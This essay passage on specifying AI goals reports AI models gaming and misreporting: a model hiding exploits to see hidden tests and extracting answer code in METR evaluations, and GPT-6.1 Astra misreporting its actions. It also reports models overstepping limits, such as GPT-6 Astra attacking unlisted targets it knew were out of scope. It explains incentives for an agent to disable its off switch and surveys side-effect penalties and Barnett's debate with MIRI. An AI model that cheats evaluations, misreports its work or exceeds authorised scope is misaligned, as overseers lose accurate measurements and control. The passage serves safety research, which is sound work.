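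The model often found ways to pass without doing the task. In one case it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR counts this as cheating, and detected it more often in this model than in any other public model it had run with the same type of agent software. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

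| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Even the lowest figure depends on METR's ability to detect cheating, and detected cheating is itself a proxy for actual cheating. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol.

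Still, the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the entire difference comes from whether a passed test counts as a finished task. The three methods would have given the same estimate for a weaker model that never found the loopholes. This is the effect Goodhart described, though the cheating harmed nobody and METR's staff could recognise it once they looked.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a different kind of failure. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems taken from real bug reports in open-source software. A model is given the report and the code, and must produce a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Three experts checked each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. The paper reports that engineers later re-examined 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64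 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

About 35.5% of the 138 problems had tests that required particular details of the code. One test loaded a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix under any other name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description did not ask for, and a further 5.1% had other flaws. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model often failed, so the combined 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the 500.

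These tests mostly rejected correct answers, so the audit is not evidence that models looked for loopholes. But the flaws mattered more as scores rose, and the benchmark increasingly measured memory. A model that has already solved the fair problems can improve only on the unfair ones, which are easiest to pass if it has memorised the original fix from its training data. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a recollection of the release notes that had introduced the option the tests required.

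OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then began checking those tasks for flaws too.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks that a program can check but did worse where success depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by the models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model heavily on anything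 with an automatic check, so the proxies most exposed to optimisation are the ones that machines can compute.

### Searching less hard

Approximate concepts serve people well, perhaps partly because people don't search very far for things that fit them. A shopper looking for strawberries picks a good punnet from the nearest shelf. If an AI's search were similarly limited, an approximate definition might be enough for it too. Researchers call this kind of limited search *mild optimisation*.

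Theorem 3 of Marklund and colleagues supports the idea. Begin with $P_0$, which chooses at random among the best uninformed policies, the robots lying on the floor. Let $\hat f(\pi)$ be the expected proxy reward of policy $\pi$. The agent then picks policy $\pi$ with probability

$$\hat P_\lambda(\pi)=\frac{P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}}{Z_\lambda},$$

where $Z_\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\lambda$ represents optimisation pressure. At $\lambda=0$ the agent ignores the proxy, and as $\lambda$ grows it concentrates on the policies with the highest scores. The theorem states that for any amount of information $K>0$, however small, there is a proxy carrying at most $K$ bits and a pressure $\lambda>0$ at which the agent does better on average than $V_0$. The only condition is that some of the starting policies are sometimes truly better than others. Marklund and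 colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law, since too much pressure brings catastrophe and too little brings no benefit.

The proof uses a proxy equal to a tiny multiple of the true reward plus random noise. A slight push towards higher scores makes better policies a little more likely, while the noise cancels out on average. A strawberry detector's errors are not random, because it scores pincushions too highly every time. The theorem also shows only that a safe and useful $\lambda$ exists, not how to find it or how large the gain will be.

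The Outcome Pump works by the same mathematics. It changes the probability of each future according to that future's chance of escaping a reset, so the result depends on both the score and the future's original probability. Suppose firefighters had a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the mother out, and an explosion had a 1 in 100,000 chance of throwing her out. If the user had asked only for her to be outside, the firefighters would have been 1,000 times more likely than the explosion. If the score rewards distance so steeply that it favours the explosion by a factor of a million, the explosion becomes 1,000 times more likely than the firefighters.

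Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) provides a guarantee for this kind of restraint. It ranks the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of taking the best. Anything the trusted source does with probability $\varepsilon$ then happens with probability at most $\varepsilon/q$. If at least one object in a hundred in a market is a strawberry and one in ten million is a freak pincushion, a system that picked at random from the top 1% of detector scores would choose a freak pincushion with probability at most one in 100,000, however many objects it examined.

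Developers of language models already limit optimisation in rougher ways, by penalising a model for drifting too far from its original version during reinforcement learning or by stopping the training early. The thresholds that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua attach to their requirements instead weaken the incentive to keep raising a score, because a detector score of 0.999 is then worth no more than 0.95. But a threshold does not determine which of the many passing outcomes the system chooses, so if the pincushion passes, the threshold gives the system no reason to prefer the fruit.

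How far mild optimisation can go depends on the task. Many ordinary plans put a strawberry on a plate, so a system can stay close to them and still succeed, but no ordinary plan copies a strawberry cell by cell. If a biologist's typical plans for copying one worked once in $10^{15}$ attempts, a quantilizer would need a $q$ of about $10^{-15}$ to have a reasonable chance of success. Its guarantee would then give no protection against a disaster that those typical plans cause once in ten million attempts. People would have to split the work into familiar steps, as some commenters on the copying task propose, or give the system a trusted source of plans much better than human habit.

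## Why "do not destroy the world" is hard to state

A flawed goal would matter less if designers could add a reliable rule against serious damage. People can tolerate a robot that sometimes fetches a pincushion instead of a strawberry, as long as it does nothing terrible in the process. Such a rule is hard to write, even though almost everyone agrees on what it should forbid.

Both "destroy" and "the world" are fuzzy. If "the world" means the planet, an AI that killed everyone but left the Earth in its orbit would obey the rule. If it means everything on the planet, moving a chair changes it, and somebody has to decide how much change counts as destruction. People also disagree about whether some drastic changes would count. Yudkowsky might call a future of blissful experiences inside machines the end of the world, but Carlsmith's friends who would be content with that future would not.

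Oversights also do more harm in a prohibition than in a goal. Only a few clear cases satisfy a goal such as "a fruit from Sally's punnet", whereas a prohibition allows everything that is not on its list, including harms that nobody thought to add. Arbital's *Low impact* therefore describes another approach, in which the AI avoids disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects of any kind. A *side effect* is a change to the world that the task did not call for, so this is a general form of the "nothing else" in the strawberry-copying task. Yudkowsky hoped that "have fewer side effects" would be simpler to define than "avoid bad effects", because it does not need a list of everything that matters to people.

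### Every action changes something

The simplest version, telling an AI to affect as few things as possible, fails because every action affects everything. Even twitching a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that eventually exert tiny forces on atoms across the galaxy. Every action therefore gets the same maximum penalty, so the penalty cannot influence the AI's choice. Designers might not notice this at first, because an AI with a crude world model might predict that moving a cup affects only the cup, and so behave carefully in training. It would become careless once it knew enough physics to predict the other effects.

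AI researchers met a related difficulty when they first tried to describe actions in logic. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that to prove formally that one person could telephone another, they had to assume that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts that could change, a programmer might need 100,000 statements, nearly all of them recording that an action does not change a fact. McCarthy and Hayes called this the *frame problem*. Logicians later found compact ways to state that an action changes only the facts listed for it. These help a program predict what will stay the same, but they do not specify what it should avoid changing. Spizzirri's "extended frame problem" is a different difficulty, about values that no longer fit new situations.

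A better measure of side effects would count how much things change. Suppose that designers had a measure of distance between any two outcomes, and that it worked whether the AI described the world in atoms, quarks or everyday objects. This already assumes a solution to much of the ontology problem. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy of doing nothing. The penalty for another policy $\pi_k$ is then proportional to the expected distance between the outcomes of the two policies:

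$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert (o\mid\pi_0) - (o\mid\pi_k)\rVert\,\right].$$

Arbital gives the example of an AI asked to cure cancer under this penalty. Weather is chaotic, so even a small movement of air eventually rearranges the whole atmosphere. Since the AI will change the weather whatever it does, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid sending a hurricane somewhere on purpose. The AI could also reduce its penalty by preventing changes, for example by editing its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing.

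### What to compare the world with

A penalty for side effects needs a *baseline*, the state of the world with which designers compare the actual one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure the distance from it. At each step $t$, their agent is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and receives

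$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the deviation from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent that has to make an omelette earns enough to justify breaking the eggs, while an agent crossing a room gains only a second or two by walking through a vase instead of around it.

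The most obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. But the world also changes without the agent. In a test set in a conveyor-belt restaurant, a dish of sushi moves towards a hungry customer who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent that has to keep the world in its starting state has a reason to take the sushi off the belt.

The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase about to fall off a conveyor belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole. The agent takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward, and puts the vase back so that it breaks. Similarly, an AI that cured cancer might kill enough people to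 keep the death rate where it would have been.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. Under this *stepwise inaction baseline*, the agent is penalized once for moving the vase and has no reason to put it back. Designers still have to allow for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, comparing the options at the moment of breaking shows no difference, because by then the vase would break whether or not the agent acted. Designers can account for this by simulating what would follow from acting and from doing nothing, assuming the agent does nothing afterwards, and comparing the two futures.

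This baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road with coffee in the car. If the agent stopped acting at any moment, the car would crash and spill the coffee, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it while driving. A baseline of "keep following the road" would fix this, but it applies only to driving, and nobody has a way to define a sensible default for every task.

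### Relative reachability

One way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. An agent that breaks one vase can never get back, so it pays the maximum penalty and has no further reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many states the agent's actions have put out of reach. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

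$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $\gamma_r$ is a number up to 1 that makes distant states count as harder to reach. With $\gamma_r=0.99$, a state ten steps away has reachability of about 0.90. *Relative reachability* compares the agent's current state $c$ with the baseline $b$. It is the average loss of reachability over all $n$ possible states $z$:

$$D(c,b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z}\max\left(0,\;R(b;z)-R(c;z)\right).$$

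Suppose a room contains ten vases, each either whole or broken, and nothing else in it matters. It has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible states, and with $\gamma_r=1$ all of them are reachable while every vase is whole. Breaking one vase makes 512 states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all ten leaves a single reachable state, for a penalty of 0.999. The penalty rises with each broken vase, but after nine are broken, breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value and learning the weights from human feedback. That might correct the imbalance, but it would bring human values back into a measure that was attractive because it didn't need them.

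They tested the penalties in small grid worlds, where an agent moves one square at a time. Each agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts, using the best of eight values of $\beta$, and scores were averaged over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the behaviour the test is meant to catch. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, but relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0 because the agent took the sushi away. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, and relative reachability with $\gamma_r=0.99$ and the inaction baseline scored 0. So a badly designed penalty can be worse than none. In a third world, the agent could reach its goal quickly by pushing a box into a corner from which nobody could recover it. An agent with no penalty scored 0 there, and relative reachability scored close to 1 with every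 baseline. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline did well in all three worlds.

The method in its exact form does not scale beyond such worlds, since it computes reachability between every pair of states.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues start from the assumption that designers will get the reward wrong and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has meanwhile broken the equipment it would need to do the right thing. Since nobody knows the right reward yet, they have the agent preserve its ability to pursue many other rewards, called auxiliary goals. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward that the agent could collect under auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces the task reward $R$ with

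$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator sums the changes in how well the agent could pursue the auxiliary goals. The denominator keeps the penalty on a comparable scale across situations, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A robot can reach a strawberry by smashing through a vase, which scores 1.0 on the task, or by walking round it, which scores 0.95 because it takes longer. The only auxiliary goal is to arrange flowers in a vase, and its attainable value is 0.9 while the vase is whole and 0.1 once it is broken. With $\lambda=1$, and leaving out the denominator for simplicity, the totals are

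$$1.0-|0.1-0.9|=0.2 \quad\text{for smashing,}\qquad 0.95-|0.9-0.9|=0.95\quad\text{for walking round.}$$

The robot walks round the vase, and it would do so for any $\lambda$ above 0.0625.

If there is a second vase in the cupboard, the robot could still arrange flowers after smashing the first one, so the auxiliary value stays at 0.9. Smashing the vase then scores 1.0, against 0.95 for leaving it intact, even if it was the last thing that Sally's grandmother made. An auxiliary goal about that particular vase would save it, but only if someone had thought to add one or a random goal happened to cover it. The penalty also depends on what the *agent* can still achieve, so an agent that could build a perfect replacement in a minute would lose almost nothing by smashing the original. Greater ability could therefore make the penalty weaker.

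The penalty applies to gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch would raise the value of nearly every auxiliary goal.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. Each attempt lasted at most 20 steps. Each of the 30 auxiliary goals gave every state a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent learned the values of these goals from 6,000 practice attempts. The main version of AUP also had a perfect model of its surroundings and compared futures nine steps ahead.

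| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model of the world | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalty on losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
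| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The relative reachability agent here used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also penalised gains, so the table mostly shows the effect of those two choices.

In the crate world, five random auxiliary goals were enough. The forum post *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* gives the usual explanation that the ability to pursue the true reward is correlated with the ability to pursue many others. The tiny grid also helped, because a random goal there assigns a number to every possible state, including those with the crate in the corner, whereas nobody can list all the states of a house.

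Once an attempt ends, the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so the fraction in the formula equals 1 and reaching the goal is worth $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, this value is negative, and the agent was too cautious to ever finish its task.

In 2020, Turner and colleagues used AUP in SafeLife, a larger game based on the Game of Life, and found that a single random auxiliary goal prevented many side effects. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna discussed measuring side effects by an agent's ability to carry out possible future tasks. Turner returned to AUP in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced the auxiliary values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusted $\lambda$ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.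 This guarantee is useful for mistakes that people can observe and survive, but much less useful for an outcome that can happen only once.

### Effects that people want

Some side effects are the reason people request a task. People who ask an AI to paint their cars pink want to notice the new colour, and people who ask for a cancer cure want fewer deaths. Designers could exempt every consequence of completing the task, but then an AI could paint the cars with pink nanomachines that keep copying themselves, because the copying is also a consequence of the paint job. To forbid the copying but let owners notice the colour, designers would have to separate good consequences from bad ones. Low impact was an attractive goal because it seemed to make that unnecessary.

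Arbital considers separating acceptable side effects from catastrophic ones by how typical they are of the ways to do a task. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice, and few lead to a plague of machines. But someone who asks an AI to shut down a nuclear plant wants it to prevent a release of radioactivity, even if a small release is typical. The measure would also have to allow an AI to make a catastrophe less likely, even though that is an enormous effect on the future.

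Comparing an AI's actions with doing nothing can also fail when there are two AIs. Suppose each will finish the other's job if the other stops. Each can then calculate that its own actions make almost no difference, although together they change a great deal. According to Arbital, Stuart Armstrong, who made early proposals for low-impact AI, noticed this problem.

An imperfect measure of impact might still be useful if people stay involved. Operators could use it to sort a plan's effects by size, then approve the large ones they wanted and question the rest. The measure would not need to tell good effects from bad, as long as it missed no large ones. However, an AI that preferred approved plans might try to influence what the operators approve.

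### How modest the demand is

Yudkowsky is not asking for a perfect definition of destruction. In his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he says he would accept a powerful AI that did some vital engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not require provable alignment, agreement with exact human values, or certainty that an AI will not kill everyone. He thinks practically all of the difficulty lies in getting the chance of killing everyone below near-certainty.

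A bar this low avoids most of the fuzziness. Borderline cases of "destroy" don't matter when the question is whether anybody survives, and people with opposed moral views could agree on the answer. But people would apply this test after the event. A formal goal for an AI such as "at least seven billion people remain alive" would still need definitions of "person" and "alive" that work in the AI's own model of the world, and an AI could meet it by keeping everyone unconscious in storage. Yudkowsky's main worry in the list is instead that people would have to get things right on the first attempt with a dangerous system, after training it only in safe conditions.

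### Staying within authorised scope

The closest test of this prohibition that developers now run is whether an AI agent stays within its authorised scope, meaning the actions and systems its user has permitted. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done.

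Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Choosing AUP's $\lambda$ involves a similar trade-off, because a low value permits damage and a high one produces an agent that never finishes.

Some failures of scope come from a badly stated limit. An agent told to "fix the website" might reasonably be unsure whether it may restart the server. Other failures happen even when the limit is clear. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave the earlier GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that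 other people install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope, and the model attacked unlisted targets anyway. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead, on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

That instruction was an allow-list, which avoids the gaps in a list of prohibitions, and computer systems are easy to list. A clearer specification would not have helped, because the model had already worked out that the action was not allowed. The failure is closer to an inner alignment problem, because the model did not adopt the limit as its own. The institute had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards for these tests, and nobody was harmed. The model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

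OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. This limits what a model can affect without requiring anyone to define a scope or rely on the model to respect it, but it also rules out every task that needs the internet.

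## Whether a language model's understanding already counts as a specification

A current language model will not classify a wax fruit as a strawberry. It will usually classify white strawberries as strawberries and green ones as unripe strawberries. The model learned these distinctions mostly from text, without anyone writing rules for them. So a program that needs to determine whether something is a strawberry, or whether a plan would do serious harm, could query a model. Designers may already have the specification that earlier researchers could not write.

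### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett made the best-known version of this argument in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. He addressed it to Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI.

Barnett defines specifying human values as having a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is, in a form that people can read and use. An AI that merely understands human values does not provide such a function, because it might lie about them or refuse to answer. Designers could in principle connect the function to a system that searches for outcomes with high scores.

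He then argues that MIRI's researchers had called this hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares thought this was a fairly realistic picture of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. MIRI's research agenda from the same year treated writing out people's intentions for a machine as close to hopeless, even for simple tasks.

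GPT-4 could do much of what they had called hard. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said, and stated its judgments in words people could read directly. Barnett judged it nearly as good as an average person at telling good outcomes from bad ones, at least in text. He was willing to bet that models able to handle other media would soon match people.

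The argument also works only if an ordinary person's judgement is good enough. Barnett takes this standard from MIRI's own writing. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is about everything one person would want from a rescue, and the judgements involved are all in that person's brain. In his 2022 list of dangers, Yudkowsky also says he is not asking for exact human values.

Barnett concludes that specifying values is easier than MIRI had suggested, and that its researchers should be more optimistic about alignment. He suspects that MIRI expected computers to understand language only just before they became dangerous, too late to help. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language this well so early. Barnett does not claim that MIRI expected advanced AI to misunderstand people, and he had to repeat this because readers kept attributing the claim to him. He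 also does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that the problem is completely solved.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He says the difficulty is getting a complicated goal into an AI's preferences, as he does in his note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. If designers' method of doing this is unreliable, a complicated goal is more dangerous than a simple one.

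Barnett had already separated the two problems, so this reply does not refute his narrower claim. In 2024 Yudkowsky objected to that claim too, writing that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI because the function has to exist physically, perhaps as a person pressing a button. The AI can then get the button pressed without doing what the button is meant to reward, as in the webcam example. He granted that a perfect device for evaluating outcomes might simplify some approaches to alignment, though he expects those approaches to fail anyway. Barnett replied that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, and that developers can use tools with no goals of their own to watch the AI and keep the supervisor in control.

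Yudkowsky would also choose concepts such as corrigibility, low impact or mild optimisation as the goal for a superintelligence, rather than a model's picture of human moral talk. He thinks these concepts are missing from the training text because they play no part in everyday life. Another participant pointed out that people have written about all of them. However, researchers have not agreed on a definition of low impact, so a model trained on their work has no settled concept to learn.

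Bensinger expects an AI's beliefs and preferences to develop differently. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry or economics makes bad predictions, so training corrects those beliefs, but an AI with the wrong goal may make no mistakes. Suppose designers train an AI to make diamonds, and it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi while believing that it will get to do so if it makes diamonds first. It makes just as many diamonds in training as an AI that wants to make them, so training does nothing to change its goal.

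A critic answered that trainers choose what training penalises, so if half the examples test whether the AI behaves well, training will penalise bad behaviour as much as bad predictions. This is a good answer for behaviour that appears in training, but not for the pi calculator, which behaves perfectly until diamonds stop being useful to it. GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope attacks are some evidence that an AI can know a rule and still not follow it.

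Soares thinks the hard part of specifying values is finding concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimises for them, and that answers to ethical dilemmas do not show which concepts these are. He said ordinary people could not name such concepts directly, but careful people might do so indirectly, by telling the AI to work out what people would want after reflection. He would not rely on a language model's picture of people for this reflection, because small flaws in the picture could greatly change the result. He also recalled predicting, before GPT-4, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions, so GPT-4's answers to them did not surprise him.

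The participants sometimes meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked. In his older essays, Yudkowsky often meant what people would endorse if they knew more and had thought longer, which he calls *coherent extrapolated volition*. The two meanings hardly differ for strawberries. A model can report current opinion, as a random passer-by can, but working out what people would conclude after reflection that nobody has done would take new moral arguments. Barnett replied that limited tasks do not need this much, and that even on Arbital's account they should require a much smaller part of human values.

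Barnett makes a strong case for progress on ordinary judgements. Anyone can now give a program a usable test for "an edible strawberry, not a plastic one" in a sentence, which nobody could do in 2016. His weakest premise is that an ordinary person's judgement is a high enough standard, because a judge that perfectly matched the woman in the webcam example would press the button for any plastic fruit that fooled her.

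Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) continue the dispute in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, where they respond to a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares and complain that the AI safety community offers critics no standard argument to answer.

### How much information a short request carries

One participant summarised Barnett's position as a single line of code that queries GPT about what is good. On this view, designers would have to get only a few bits right because the line is short, even if human values are complicated. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary.

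Bensinger objected that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is also a short description, and that nobody thinks it helps much with alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow, lacks context and may be less capable than the AI, while developers could build a language model into the AI's own reasoning. That is a real advantage, but people always had short descriptions of human values, such as "whatever Sally would say". Language models add a judge that developers can copy and consult millions of times.

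Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger suggested measuring how complicated a goal is *given* the AI's world model. "Strawberry" takes a long program to define from scratch, but it may take only a few more bits once a model represents strawberries. This helps the designers only if the intended goal is also the easiest one for training to find. The goal "whatever the judge scores highly" is just as short to specify, and it fits the training record at least as well.

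A model judge can get the bits that the theorem of Marklund and colleagues demands from two places: its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the request. Let $\theta$ be the weights and $m$ a request of $|m|$ bits, which together determine the proxy $\hat r$. Then the standard rules of information theory give

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\;\le\;\mathbb{I}(r^*;\theta)+|m|.$$

A thirty-word request contains at most about 1,400 bits as plain text. If a safe proxy needs 2.3 million bits, as in the invented example above, nearly all of them have to come from the model's weights. The weights have enough room, since a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 200 gigabytes. So a short request can satisfy the theorem if the weights contain the right information. The designer does not have to supply that information personally, because the people who wrote the training text already have.

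The same calculation works against Barnett if the larger estimate of millions of terabytes for a software agent is right, because that is at least five million times the size of this model.

Which estimate applies depends on how well judgements carry over to new outcomes. Text contains plenty of evidence about what people think of plastic fruit, burning buildings and broken vases, and language models clearly apply it to everyday cases that nobody has described. Nobody has shown that they can also apply it to outcomes that only a superhuman agent could bring about.

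A pretrained judge also fits poorly with the theorem's assumption that the proxy is connected to the environment only through what the designer wants. Training on text about the world gives a model a good deal of information about which outcomes are achievable. In the simple case with a million groups of outcomes, a designer who knew which group was achievable would have to rank only that group correctly. This supports Barnett, although the model's information may be out of date by the time a much more capable agent uses it.

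Under the theorem, enough information is necessary for safety but not sufficient. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, allows a catastrophic proxy. The proof constructs a proxy that counts as a good approximation of human values but still leads a strong optimiser to disaster. However, the paper calls this construction "not particularly natural" and says that most natural proxies will probably be well aligned when the approximation is close. The result also fails in a special case where the test of the proxy covers only the single worst outcome, because the proxy then has to get that outcome right. Only experiments can settle whether a trained model's mistakes are like those of the constructed proxy or the natural ones.

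### Judges, rubrics and constitutions

A *model judge* is a language model that scores outcomes or actions against a description in words. Developers give it the description and a record of what the system did, such as a written answer, a log or a photograph, then train the system to get high scores. The description replaces the reward function that a programmer would otherwise write.

A *rubric* splits the description into separate criteria. Let $c_k$ be a criterion, $w_k$ its weight, and $J(o,c_k)$ the judge's verdict on outcome $o$, which is 1 if the outcome meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. A common way to combine the verdicts is

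$$\hat r(o)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,J(o,c_k)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A rubric for fetching fruit might give 5 points for an edible strawberry on the plate, 2 for taking it from Sally's punnet and 3 for leaving the rest of the kitchen undamaged. An agent that fetches the right strawberry and breaks a vase scores 0.7, while an agent that does nothing scores 0.3. Even if the judge is right about every criterion, the rubric scores breaking the vase above doing nothing, because its weights are badly chosen. Developers can make avoiding damage a condition for getting any points, but then they have to decide what counts as damage.

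OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical advice, uses rubrics on a larger scale. In it, 262 physicians helped write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer met them. Its verdicts agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with one another. This supports Barnett's claim about human-level judgement, though the physicians had to supply the criteria.

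A *constitution* is a list of general principles that applies to many tasks. In the method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares two answers and says which one better follows a principle. Developers then train a second network, the preference model, to predict these choices. The usual formula for the probability that answer $o$ beats answer $o'$ is

$$P(o\succ o')=\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat r(o')-\hat r(o)}},$$

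so an answer with a reward 2 points higher should win about 88% of comparisons. The reward comes from the preference model, while the constitution only influenced the choices that trained it. Marklund and colleagues include rewards derived from a constitution among those that their theorem covers.

One reason for the extra network is that calling a language model is slow and expensive. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, estimate that a GPT-4 call takes 1 to 10 seconds and costs 1 to 10 US cents, while a simple reward function takes microseconds. At the low end of both ranges, ten million calls made one after another would take 116 days and cost $100,000. Developers can run calls in parallel or train a small network to copy the judge's verdicts. That network is another proxy, because it can be wrong where the judge was right.

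### Reward code written by language models

A language model can also write the reward function. Su and colleagues think this will make hand-written rewards obsolete. They describe a robot that learns to pick up and drop the same screw repeatedly because its engineers gave it points for picking up screws. They hope that engineers will instead describe the job in words and have a language model assign the points.

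Their main evidence is Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 reads a simulator's source code and a short description of a task, then writes reward code. Eureka trains a robot on each of several versions and uses the results to improve the code. On 29 simulated robotics tasks, its rewards did better than those of human specialists on 83%, with an average improvement of 52%. But while it wrote the code, Eureka had access to a measure of success that someone had already specified. GPT-4 found a reward that helped a robot learn to do well on that measure. Su and colleagues propose five experiments to test their wider claims about groups of agents.

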